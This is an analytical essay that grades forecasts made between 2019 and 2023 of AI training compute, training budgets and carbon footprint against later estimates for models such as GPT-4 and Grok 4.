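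A larger problem is that developers don't have to keep improving at ImageNet. They put their growing budgets into language models, where a single training run improves performance on many tasks. Spending on training can therefore rise a hundredfold even as returns on an old benchmark collapse. Thompson and colleagues were right that progress had depended on compute and that much of the extra compute came from running more machines for longer, which costs more. But they drew a conclusion about deep learning in general from evidence about the cost of accuracy on particular tests.

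### Pesenti's ceiling

Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, made a forecast that is much easier to grade. In July 2019 he told a VentureBeat conference that compute would keep growing but more slowly, because nobody could keep increasing it tenfold every year. He also said that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford to spend on one experiment, according to Slashdot's *AI Has a Compute Dependency Problem, Facebook VP Says*.

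In a December 2019 interview with *Wired*, Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice president of AI, said the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year and had reached seven figures. He said it would not reach nine or ten figures because "it's not possible, nobody can afford that". He expected the field to hit a wall at some point, and said that in many ways it already had. Fudzilla (2019) and Becker's Hospital Review, in *Facebook VP*, both quote the interview.

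Pesenti was right that the tenfold pace would end and that growth would continue more slowly, but wrong that costs would stay below nine figures. GPT-4 had an amortised cost of $40 million, though its hardware cost $800 million to buy. Grok 4 cost $490 million. No final training run in the public record has reached ten figures, but Pesenti spoke of experiments, and developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. On that basis, Grok 4 may have cost between $600 million and $2 billion.

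At tenfold growth a year, costs would have reached nine figures in about two years. They actually grew two- to threefold a year and took between five and six years to get there. Pesenti was right that tenfold annual growth was impossible, but he wrongly concluded that nine-figure costs were impossible too. Slower growth made them affordable because companies had several years before each increase to see what the previous one had achieved.

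Pesenti's ceiling was also at least 200 times lower than the $20 billion limit Carey had set for a private company a year and a half earlier. Carey had based that figure on a large firm's whole research budget. Pesenti, who ran a laboratory, seems to have judged by what such a firm would then approve for one experiment. Current approvals are good evidence of next year's budget, but weak evidence of how much the same firm would spend once it expected a bigger return. Pesenti's employer, Facebook (now Meta), later became one of the world's largest buyers of AI hardware.

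### The forecast of a plateau

In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues made a forecast nearly opposite to Thompson's. They predicted that if everyone who trains models adopted the best existing practices, the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before 2030 through efficiency, without any stall in compute.

"The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink" named four practices that reduce energy use or emissions. Better model designs cut computation by a factor of 5 to 10, and chips made for machine learning do 2 to 5 times as much work per watt as general-purpose ones. Efficient cloud data centres cut energy use by another 1.4 to 2 times, and choosing a location with clean electricity cuts emissions by a further 5 to 10 times. The paper's main example compared the 2017 transformer, trained on ordinary graphics chips in an average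 data centre, with a more efficient design called Primer, trained four years later on Google's newest chips. Primer reached the same quality with 1/83 of the energy and 1/747 of the carbon emissions. Google's GLaM, a language model trained 18 months after GPT-3, scored better than GPT-3 with 2.8 times less energy and about 14 times lower emissions.

Patterson and colleagues also found that machine learning used between 10 and 15 per cent of Google's electricity during one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021, mostly to run finished models. It accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of Google's floating-point operations, so operations are a poor guide to energy use. Fetching a number from memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as a simple calculation on it, which is why they objected to Schwartz and colleagues' proposal to use operations as the measure. Data centres as a whole gave further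 cause for optimism, since their worldwide electricity use rose only 6 per cent between 2010 and 2018 while their computing capacity rose 550 per cent.

Google's electricity use rose by 26 per cent, from 12.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so machine learning's use would have risen by the same percentage even if its share of the total stayed constant. Its share could also have risen within the range of 10 to 15 per cent, in which case the increase could have been much larger.

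The efficiency gains are large but too slow to offset the growth of frontier compute. Of the 83-fold saving in energy, a factor of 4.2 comes from a model that needed less computation. The remaining factor of about 20 over four years means that energy per unit of work fell by a factor of roughly 2.1 a year. Frontier compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so even if that rate of saving continued, the energy used by the largest runs would still about double annually. The full rate can't continue, because part of the saving comes from moving out of an average data centre into an efficient one. Google's data centres already had overheads of only about 10 per cent, which leaves little more to save there.

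Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. Patterson and colleagues estimated that all their practices together could cut energy use by a factor of about 100 at most. Even if Grok 4 had achieved that full saving over GPT-3, which already ran on machine-learning chips in an efficient data centre, it would have used about 16 times as much electricity.

Thompson and colleagues had held the technology's efficiency constant while the demand for accuracy rose. Patterson and colleagues let efficiency rise, but their main example held the model's quality constant. In practice, developers improved efficiency and spent the savings on larger models. Patterson and colleagues had noted in a 2021 footnote that cheaper training might lead more people to train models and so raise energy use. They also suggested that budget limits might help explain the stable share at Google, but budgets soon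 grew very quickly.

Later evidence partly supports the plateau forecast for individual tasks. *Counting Carbon* (2023) covers 95 models from nine years and finds no consistent rise in emissions within each task. Emissions from training translation models peaked in 2019 and then fell. But the sample is a cross-section of published research, most of which doesn't involve frontier training runs. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) finds that the impacts of training language models have kept growing despite efforts to cut carbon. When companies replace chips early to save electricity, extra manufacturing emissions also offset some of the savings, and the plateau forecast did not count those emissions.

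Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measured from the feed* that services which generate video from text will use 724 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, close to 5 per cent of what all of Google used in 2020. Training accounts for about a third of that, nearly 190 times the electricity used to train GPT-3. It also accounts for a similar share of the estimated 124,000 tonnes of emissions, or about 70 times the emissions from training GPT-3. These figures are rough; the training estimate scales up a few small open-source runs, and the plausible range for total emissions spans a factor of 17. The figures cover only specialised video services, but Coignion and colleagues say that electricity demand from data centres in general is rising fast.

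The plateau forecast runs to the end of the decade and depended on practices that not everyone adopted, but so far the evidence is against it. Coignion and colleagues' scenarios also suggest that better practice wouldn't have been enough. If the number, length and resolution of videos stayed at 2026 levels and training runs used no more energy, expected technical improvements would cut emissions by about two-fifths by 2030. If use and quality grow as in their main scenario, emissions rise 74-fold despite the same improvements, and electricity use reaches 54 TWh, three and a half times Google's total for 2020. Holding emissions level would take efficiency gains of about 75 per cent a year, compared with the 10 per cent Coignion and colleagues assume.

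In their model, emissions themselves do not slow the growth. The only restraint they mention is cost. Video is so expensive to generate that providers have a reason to limit it, and OpenAI shut down Sora, its video service, in 2026.

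## Numerical forecasts of training budgets, 2020 to 2023

Pesenti gave a ceiling for the cost of AI experiments but no dates. Between 2020 and 2023, other forecasters predicted the cost or compute of the largest training run in particular years. Most expected growth to continue but slow. This is a weaker claim than Pesenti's, and readers can check it against later estimates.

### Cotra's billion-dollar run

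In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that would reshape the economy. The estimate required a forecast of training budgets. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collected Cotra's assumptions and the reasons for them.

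Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, in 2020 dollars. Spending would then double about every two years until 2040, and more slowly from 2040 until it reached 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. After that, it would grow with that economy at about 3 per cent a year. Hadshar summarises the path after 2025 as a doubling every 2.5 years.

The most expensive training run in a published paper at the time was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft. It cost roughly $1 million, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of posts. Cotra guessed that companies had already trained unpublished models two to eight times as large. To get from there to $1 billion in five years, costs had to rise about threefold a year. She argued that companies like Google had the money, and that several would spend a few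 hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little. She also noted that $1 billion fitted the trend in OpenAI's *AI and compute*, but that trend had ended around 2018, so it was poor support for her forecast.

She based her 2040 estimate on how much a company could raise. The leading technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values of up to about $1 trillion, and they could borrow perhaps half of their market value. That would pay for a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Since a whole project might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final run, she estimated that this compute would cost $100 billion. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two years.

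Cotra calculated the doubling time by drawing a line between two assumed budgets, without evidence about how fast budgets can rise. She had good reasons to think a company could find $100 billion, but much weaker reasons to think it would take until 2040.

Like Carey, Cotra based the cap of 1 per cent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. At their peaks they took 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. She set the cap above those levels because she expected AI to be worth more, economically and strategically. On her assumptions spending reaches the cap only in the 2040s, so the cap had no effect on her forecasts for this decade.

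Her central forecast for 2025 was about twice too high. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost an estimated $490 million, more than her conservative forecast of $300 million. Her forecasts for earlier years missed by more. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, cost about $40 million. Her forecasts also covered unpublished models, so secret runs could in principle have met those milestones. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely than before.

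Her implied forecast of compute was more accurate than her forecast of cost. In 2020 she assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. The two errors roughly cancelled because she had overestimated spending by a factor of two and underestimated price-performance by a factor of about 2.5.

That luck did not carry over to her 2022 update, which raised the price-performance figure to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. She gave three reasons: a newer Nvidia chip was two to three times as powerful, big companies paid only a third to a half of the rental prices she had used, and utilisation had risen from a third to about a half. All three corrections were sensible, but with a $1 billion budget they imply a run nearly eight times the size of Grok 4.

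### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 experts on AI and other existential risks. They worked in teams through four stages, exchanged written arguments and summarised each team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

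For one question, participants forecast how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They gave a median and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Just over 30 superforecasters and fewer than 20 experts answered, and only a handful of the experts specialised in AI.

The superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million for 2024, about $100 million for 2030 and about $300 million for 2050. Their typical 95th-percentile forecasts were $70 million for 2024, $250 million for 2030 and roughly $1 billion for 2050. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the experts' median for 2024 was $60 million. Their range implied growth of 5.7 to 19.5 per cent a year, which would multiply spending between fourfold and a hundredfold from 2024 to 2050. The experts had begun with much higher forecasts than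 the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion.

GPT-4 had already cost more to train than the superforecasters predicted for 2024. Its training ended two months before the tournament closed, and Epoch AI first estimated the cost at $43 million to $50 million, then later at $40 million. OpenAI had not yet announced the model, so participants couldn't have known this.

By the deadline, the gap was far larger. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, after training it with about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and much of the training probably took place in 2024. At Grok 4's cost per operation, it would have cost around $450 million. That is 13 times the superforecasters' median for 2024, more than seven times the experts' median for that year, and above the superforecasters' median for 2050.

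Forecasters who gave low figures had mostly taken current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Those who gave high ones had looked for what a company or government might eventually pay, and assumed spending would climb quickly towards it. Several arguments for low figures were plausible at the time:

- Training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and major companies were cutting costs.
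- Growth at the recent pace couldn't last. One team cited a post on AI Impacts, the site that had published Carey's calculation.
- Cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth of models.
- A shortage of training data would keep language models small.
- Nobody thought it wise to train for more than a few months, which might limit what one experiment could cost.

The last argument fails because a limit on training duration doesn't limit cost if developers can add chips, which they did. Developers again spent the savings from efficiency on larger runs. The claim that costs were stable was roughly true of published models, but the participants were relying on an out-of-date record. Some participants argued for higher figures on the grounds that well-funded rivals were competing and that more valuable AI would attract more money.

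ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament closed, and nobody should expect the forecasters to have foreseen the investment that followed. But a 95th-percentile forecast is supposed to leave room for surprises, and theirs left little. Cotra, who forecast two years earlier with less information, had allowed for a training run costing more than ten times their upper figure.

The forecasters also underestimated AI in other ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's own review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers 38 questions with known answers. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts in the field had given them 24.6 per cent. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.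 The review does not grade the spending question.

### Carey's method with a slower trend

Also in 2022, Epoch AI published *Projecting compute trends*, which extrapolated the growth of training compute but did not forecast prices or budgets year by year. The paper reran Carey's calculation to estimate when fast growth would give way to something like Moore's law. It replaced his 3.5-month doubling time with the six-month doubling time from its own data, which covered more than a hundred models, and considered three scenarios for how quickly computation would get cheaper.

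| Scenario | Time for prices to fall tenfold | Growth of run cost (orders of magnitude a year) | Years until the money runs out | Extra years from specialised chips | Epoch AI's total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 0.52 | 8.3 | almost none | about 8 | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 0.46 | 9.4 | 3 | about 12 | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 0.35 | 12.2 | 6 | about 18 | 5% |

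The third and fourth columns reproduce Epoch AI's totals by applying Carey's formula with the 4.3 orders of magnitude of headroom he allowed a government. The totals therefore assume that somebody will eventually spend 1 per cent of American GDP on one run. With Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a private company, the bearish case would last a little over six years, until 2028.

Slowing the trend from a 3.5-month to a six-month doubling time added about three years to Carey's result for a government and put the most heavily weighted date for the end of fast growth at 2030. That date is now common in arguments about a slowdown, and it was already in print in 2022 as the result of a budget calculation.

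Epoch AI then simulated 10,000 paths in which growth slowed gradually from the fast rate towards a doubling about every 20 months. The central projection for the largest model of 2025 was 10^25.90 FLOP, or about 8 × 10^25, with a range from 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. Grok 3 used nearly six times the central figure and more than three times the upper bound. For 2030, the central projection was 10^28.67 FLOP and the lower bound was 10^26.71, or about 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 roughly matched that lower bound five years early.

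The paper cautioned that "we present projections, not predictions". Its main reason for doubting the numbers was that Moore's law might break down, which would have made the projections too high, but they turned out to be too low.

The projection was low because it started too low. Working backwards from its 2025 figure gives a starting point of 1 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and GPT-4 used at least ten times that. The assumed slowdown had little effect, since with a reversion date in 2030 the formula in the post still gives the fast rate 93 per cent of the weight in 2025. The doubling time was also about right. If compute had doubled every six months from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP in August 2022, it would have reached about 6 × 10^26 by the time Grok 3 came out, slightly more than Grok 3 used. The range was too narrow for a forecast of the largest run, because the simulations varied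 the growth rate and the reversion date but did not allow for one developer jumping well above the trend.

The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was also far too low for one of the dates in *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*. The forecast was 17,000 petaFLOP/s-days, and the actual figure was 321,000.

### Cottier's two growth rates

In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (January 2023), Ben Cottier estimated the cost of the final training run for each of 124 models. He divided the model's training compute by the computation a dollar of hardware would buy, assuming 35 per cent utilisation and chips that lasted two years.

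Across all the models, costs had grown about threefold a year since 2009 (0.49 orders of magnitude). Among the 25 largest models since late 2015, they had grown only 1.6-fold a year (0.2 orders of magnitude, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4). Cottier took this as evidence that spending on the largest models was already growing more slowly, as Cotra had expected.

He also saw that the slower figure might be misleading, because the AlphaGo programs came early in the period and were extraordinarily expensive for their time, which made the trend through later models look flatter. By his estimates, AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million, and no published training run cost more for about four years. The two rates also couldn't both continue for long, because ordinary models would soon have cost more than the largest ones.

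Cottier then asked when a single training run would cost more than $233 billion, or 1 per cent of American GDP in 2021. His answers depended on the starting cost and the growth rate.

| Starting cost | Growth (orders of magnitude a year) | Year the cost passes $233 billion | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.49 | 2032 | 2031–2036 |
| $200 million in 2025 | 0.3 | 2036 | 2032–2065 |
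| $380 million in 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 | 2033–2062 |
| $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.2 | 2047 | 2035–2071 |

The $3.27 million is the estimated cost of training Minerva, a Google language model, which was the most expensive published training run at the time. The middle rows depend partly on Cottier's judgement. He reached the 2036 date on his own, then gave weight to other people's views and settled on 2040 as his final answer.

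Cottier's forecast of $380 million for 2025 was close, about a fifth below the estimate for Grok 4. Extending the faster trend from Minerva would have given $60 million, the same as the tournament experts' median for 2024. Individual forecasters failed to beat the trend rule elsewhere, but it would not have helped them much here because the published record left out GPT-4, which had cost about 12 times as much as Minerva. If Cottier had started from GPT-4, the faster rate would have put the $233 billion training run in 2030 instead of 2032.

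Taking other people's views into account made his estimate of the starting cost more accurate but probably made his estimate of the growth rate less accurate. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the record training cost rose about 330-fold in under eight years, or 0.32 orders of magnitude a year, close to the 0.3 he had reached alone. The comparison mixes two methods of estimating cost, but no plausible correction would bring the rate down to his revised estimate of 0.2.

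### Budgets for 2025 and growth afterwards

Two of the forecasts came within about a factor of two of the later estimates, and the others were much too low. The predicted rate of spending growth afterwards also varied between forecasts.

| Forecast | Largest run | Later estimate | Expected growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion by 2025 | $490 million | spending 1.4-fold a year |
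| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million by end of 2024 | about $450 million | spending 1.09-fold a year |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | $60 million by end of 2024 | about $450 million | spending 1.06- to 1.2-fold a year |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | compute slowing from 4-fold towards 1.5-fold a year |
| Cottier, 2023 | $380 million in 2025 | $490 million | spending 1.6-fold a year |

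Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's inputs in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He relied on a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared Epoch AI's newer data with a model that Tom Davidson built on Cotra's in 2023. Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation. Their serious error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. They expected about 30 per cent a year, and Epoch AI's figure is 200 per cent.

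Cotra based her estimate mainly on one paper, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for harder tasks. Alexander cites later research suggesting that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks because they have more room for improvement. Cotra said she spent less time on this input than on any other. The tournament's superforecasters were more accurate than she was, estimating a halving every 1.6 years compared with her estimate of every 2 to 3.5 years, though they were answering a narrower question about image classifiers.

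This error matters a great deal for predicting what AI can do, but it doesn't affect a forecast of training compute, which counts operations regardless of how well developers use them. Alexander also gives too much credit on spending when he says Cotra and Davidson more or less predicted the boom in data-centre construction. Cotra's figure covered only the compute for one final training run, and most of the money going into data centres pays for other things.

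Cotra's forecast for the years after 2025 also remains untested. If costs kept rising from Grok 4's at 2.4-fold a year, the average pace since 2016, a final training run would reach $100 billion around 2031, whereas she forecast 2040. If costs instead doubled every two years, as she expected, the largest run of 2027 would cost about $1 billion. As of July 2026, the most expensive publicly known run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which fits her slower path better than the faster one. But a year without a new record is weak evidence, because developers keep their costs private. The tournament's forecasters concluded from several years of apparently stable costs that growth might be ending, even though the run that broke the pattern had already finished.

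## The Georgetown forecast of January 2022 that the trend would break within three years

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser wrote *AI and Compute* (2022) at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, for an audience of policymakers. Its title comes from OpenAI's 2018 analysis. Unlike the budget forecasters, who asked what a developer might pay in a given year, Lohn and Musser extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling until the cost became absurd. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already.

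No other stall forecast of the period was as explicit. Lohn and Musser gave dates to the month and three separate reasons: the cost of training, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of running one job on thousands of processors. By "unsustainable" they meant that the trend could not continue, and they treated emissions as a separate matter that is easy to exaggerate. GPT-3's emissions equalled those of 460 passengers flying return between San Francisco and New York, and about six times that many people flew between the two cities every day, even in 2020.

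They also expected compute to keep growing after the break, only more slowly. Their advice to governments assumed a much bigger change than that.

### What the trend would have cost

At Google's advertised speeds and prices, one petaFLOP/s-day on its TPUs took 57 hours and cost about $450. At that rate, training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million. Lohn and Musser chose low figures to avoid exaggerating the problem, and thought $4.6 million was closer to the truth. On their trend line, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaFLOP/s-days and cost more than $450 million. They compared the costs at later points on the line with those of large public projects.

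| Comparison | Cost | When the trend line passes it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | over $20 trillion | June 2026 |

Lohn and Musser calculated these dates by assuming that compute would never get cheaper. They had some evidence for this, since cloud prices had barely moved for years and Nvidia's leading 2020 chip offered only 5 per cent more standard 32-bit operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Later chips did much better, but the forecast did not depend on constant prices. If the price of compute halved every four years, the line would pass US GDP in November 2026. If it halved every two years, the date would be May 2027, and even if it halved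 every year, the date would still fall within the decade.

Other errors have just as little effect, because doubling the cost moves a date by only 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's annual cost at 2.2 per cent of GDP, nearly three times the peak share that Epoch AI gives. Using Epoch's figure moves the Apollo date from October 2024 to about May 2024. They also assumed that chips ran at full speed. Real runs achieve 30 to 50 per cent of that, and allowing for this brings every date forward by three to six months.

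The doubling time matters far more, but the Georgetown forecast used only one. If compute had instead grown fivefold a year from GPT-3, and its price had halved every two years, the largest training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by 2027 and as much as US GDP by about 2033. The calculation is excellent evidence that the 3.4-month trend had to end, but it doesn't show when growth at any other rate would end.

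Actual budgets stayed far below the line. The line passed $490 million, the estimated cost of Grok 4, in January 2022, the month the forecast came out.

### Chips and the traffic between them

To estimate the supply of chips, Lohn and Musser started with the 123 million graphics chips that manufacturers shipped in the second quarter of 2021. Nvidia made about 15 per cent of them, or 75 million a year. It earned 37 per cent of its revenue from data centres, so they assumed that the same share of its chips, or 28 million a year, went there. Nvidia had about 80 per cent of that market, so they put the total at 35 million accelerators a year.

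If each accelerator lasts three years, data centres would hold 105 million of them. Lohn and Musser assumed that every one sustained 1.63 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a speed engineers had measured on Nvidia's A100 chip. Together they would perform about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in three years. The trend line reaches a run of that size in December 2025. To finish it by then, a developer would have had to take over every data-centre accelerator in the world by the end of 2022.

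Lohn and Musser's chip count was far too high. Manufacturers shipped about 3.85 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, including 3.76 million from Nvidia, according to industry figures reported by Data Center Dynamics. Lohn and Musser had warned in a footnote that revenue share was a poor guide to the number of chips, because a data-centre chip costs much more than a gaming one. But a tenfold error in the count moves the predicted date by less than a year, and a lower count makes it earlier.

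The later growth in supply would not have kept the trend going either. Global AI computing capacity had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At an H100's peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s and 40 per cent utilisation, the entire stock would need three years to perform 7.6 × 10^29 FLOP, and the trend line passes that total in September 2025.

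So the supply argument also rules out the 3.4-month trend, but it has almost no bearing on the runs that developers went on to attempt. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours by Epoch AI's estimate, equivalent to 28,000 chips running for a year, or 0.14 per cent of what the 2026 stock could do in that time. Shortages held developers back at times, notably in 2023, but no single run came close to using all the world's chips.

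The third argument was about communication between chips. Developers had long sped up training by giving each chip a full copy of the model and a different slice of the data. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so developers also had to put different layers on different chips, and then split individual layers across several chips.

Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters, needed 280 chips to hold one copy. Its layers were spread across 35 servers, and the eight chips in each server shared the work of every layer there. Eight copies trained side by side. (That makes 2,240 chips, half of the 4,480 that Lohn and Musser give for the whole system.)

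Splitting a model across more chips gives them more results to exchange, and the chips lose time waiting for one another. Lohn and Musser called this arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and cited experts who doubted that transformers could be spread over many more chips. This part of the forecast is hard to grade because Lohn and Musser gave no maximum number of chips and no date. According to Epoch AI, xAI built a cluster of over 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3, so the doubts were wrong at the scale developers have since reached.

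### When the trend broke

Lohn and Musser contradicted themselves about whether the trend had continued. In their introduction, they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3". A few pages later, they noted that GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOP/s-days, below the 20,000 that the trend line had already reached.

They also cited an estimate from Nvidia's engineers that training a model with a trillion parameters would take 42,000 petaFLOP/s-days. If anyone had released such a model in October 2021, it would still have been a year behind the trend. They inferred from these two cases that the slowdown might already have begun.

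The slowdown was much further along than the Georgetown paper suggested. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier, while a 3.4-month doubling would have multiplied it nearly 600-fold. GPT-3 looks fairly close to the paper's trend line because the line puts compute at the time of AlphaGo Zero at about one-fiftieth of what AlphaGo Zero used. A line with the same slope that starts from AlphaGo Zero reaches a million petaFLOP/s-days at GPT-3's release, 19 months before the paper's line does. The training cost it implies passes the cost of the Higgs search in October 2021, before the paper was published.

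Later models fell much further behind, even on the more forgiving line. The estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 3 come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Lohn and Musser's trend line (petaFLOP/s-days) | Estimated compute (petaFLOP/s-days) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | mid-2020 | 20,000 | 3,640 | 5x |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 20 million | 243,000 | 80x |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 2.1 billion | 5.3 million | 400x |

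Lohn and Musser predicted in January 2022 that the trend would break within three years, but it had already broken by then. Their broader claim that growth would slow was correct, though training compute still grew nearly 1,500-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 3, or almost fivefold a year.

### Two models that nobody had announced

Lohn and Musser also estimated how much compute it would take to train two larger models. They used equations that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020 for the least compute that could efficiently train a language model of a given size. OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, so Lohn and Musser defined it as a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3, with 17.5 trillion parameters. Training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That would require 7,600 GPUs running for a year and cost about $200 million.

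Epoch AI estimates that the real GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the paper's figure was within a factor of two. The $200 million is five times GPT-4's amortised cost, but only twice the $100 million that OpenAI claimed to have spent, which Lohn (2023) cites in *Scaling AI*.

This accuracy is partly luck. Lohn later estimated that GPT-4 would have at most about 550 billion parameters if it were a single network, roughly a thirtieth of the 17.5 trillion he and Musser had assumed. A model that large would also have needed far more compute than the 2020 equations implied.

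Google's Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, had since shown that developers were building networks too large for their training data. If data grows in proportion to parameters, training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. By that rule, training a model with a trillion parameters takes about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and training one with 17.5 trillion takes about 4 × 10^28, a thousand times the 2022 estimate. Lohn and Musser had greatly overestimated the size of the model and greatly underestimated the compute needed to train a model of that size, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

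The Georgetown paper's second model had 100 trillion parameters and would need 83,000 GPUs for a year, at a cost of over $2 billion. At the chip speed the paper assumed, that is about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 came out three years later and, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, was the first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's records. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* suggests Grok 3 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly twice that if xAI trained at lower precision. On any of these figures, Grok 3 used about as much compute as the $2 billion run would have.

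Lohn and Musser thought $2 billion was a very high price, but one a national government could easily afford. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a private company could do the same computation for about $420 million.

But xAI also had to own a cluster that could do the work. By March 2025 its Colossus system had 200,000 chips and hardware worth $7 billion, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The company had therefore spent more than three times the sum that Lohn and Musser associated with governments, and it could reuse the chips. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, later in 2025, the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 every month.

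### The advice to turn from compute to talent

Lohn and Musser concluded that AI progress would need to rely less on adding compute and more on better algorithms, better hardware and models made for specific tasks. One of their examples was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It trained for a few weeks on 16 TPUs, which probably cost tens of thousands of dollars.

They wanted the United States to concentrate on attracting and training researchers, not simply on outspending its rivals on computing power. They also urged officials planning a national computing resource for researchers to pay for technical training as well as machines.

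The advice to shift effort away from compute was the weakest part of the forecast, and the paper's own evidence counted against it. Between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold. The paper acknowledged that algorithms were not improving fast enough to replace lost growth in compute. But if compute contributes that much and can still grow fivefold a year, the end of 11.5-fold growth is a poor reason to shift effort away from it. The advice makes sense only if growth slows much further, and none of the paper's three arguments showed that it would.

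The Georgetown researchers misread the most important case of the time in the same way. When GPT-4 was slow to arrive, they suggested that OpenAI had turned from building bigger models to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, which writes computer code. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months after their report came out.

Developers have since spent heavily on computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Much of that pays for serving customers, so the total doesn't measure spending on training. But a government that had followed the advice in 2022 and treated computing power as less and less important would have been poorly prepared.

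Some of the recommendations hold up because they don't depend on the forecast. Splitting a model across thousands of chips takes rare skill, so a country needs people with that skill to use its computers well. Lohn and Musser also recommended giving outside researchers access to the largest models, because they feared that a few rich organisations would end up controlling them. That fear makes more sense if training budgets keep rising than if they stall.

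Another Washington think tank, CNAS (2024), made the same argument about the 2030s, writing that if compute growth slows then, progress could come to depend heavily on better algorithms.

### Lohn's second report

In *Scaling AI*, published in December 2023, Lohn checked the trend against newer data. He fitted a straight line and one that bends to the models that had used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. The bent line fitted far better, even after a statistical penalty for its extra parameters. He concluded that nobody was likely to regain the pace of the 2010s, and so far he has been right.

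His explanation was that diminishing returns were already weakening the drive to build larger models. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes demand for the largest models as slowing, though it still calls scaling a viable path to further progress. The evidence for falling demand was much weaker than the evidence for the bend.

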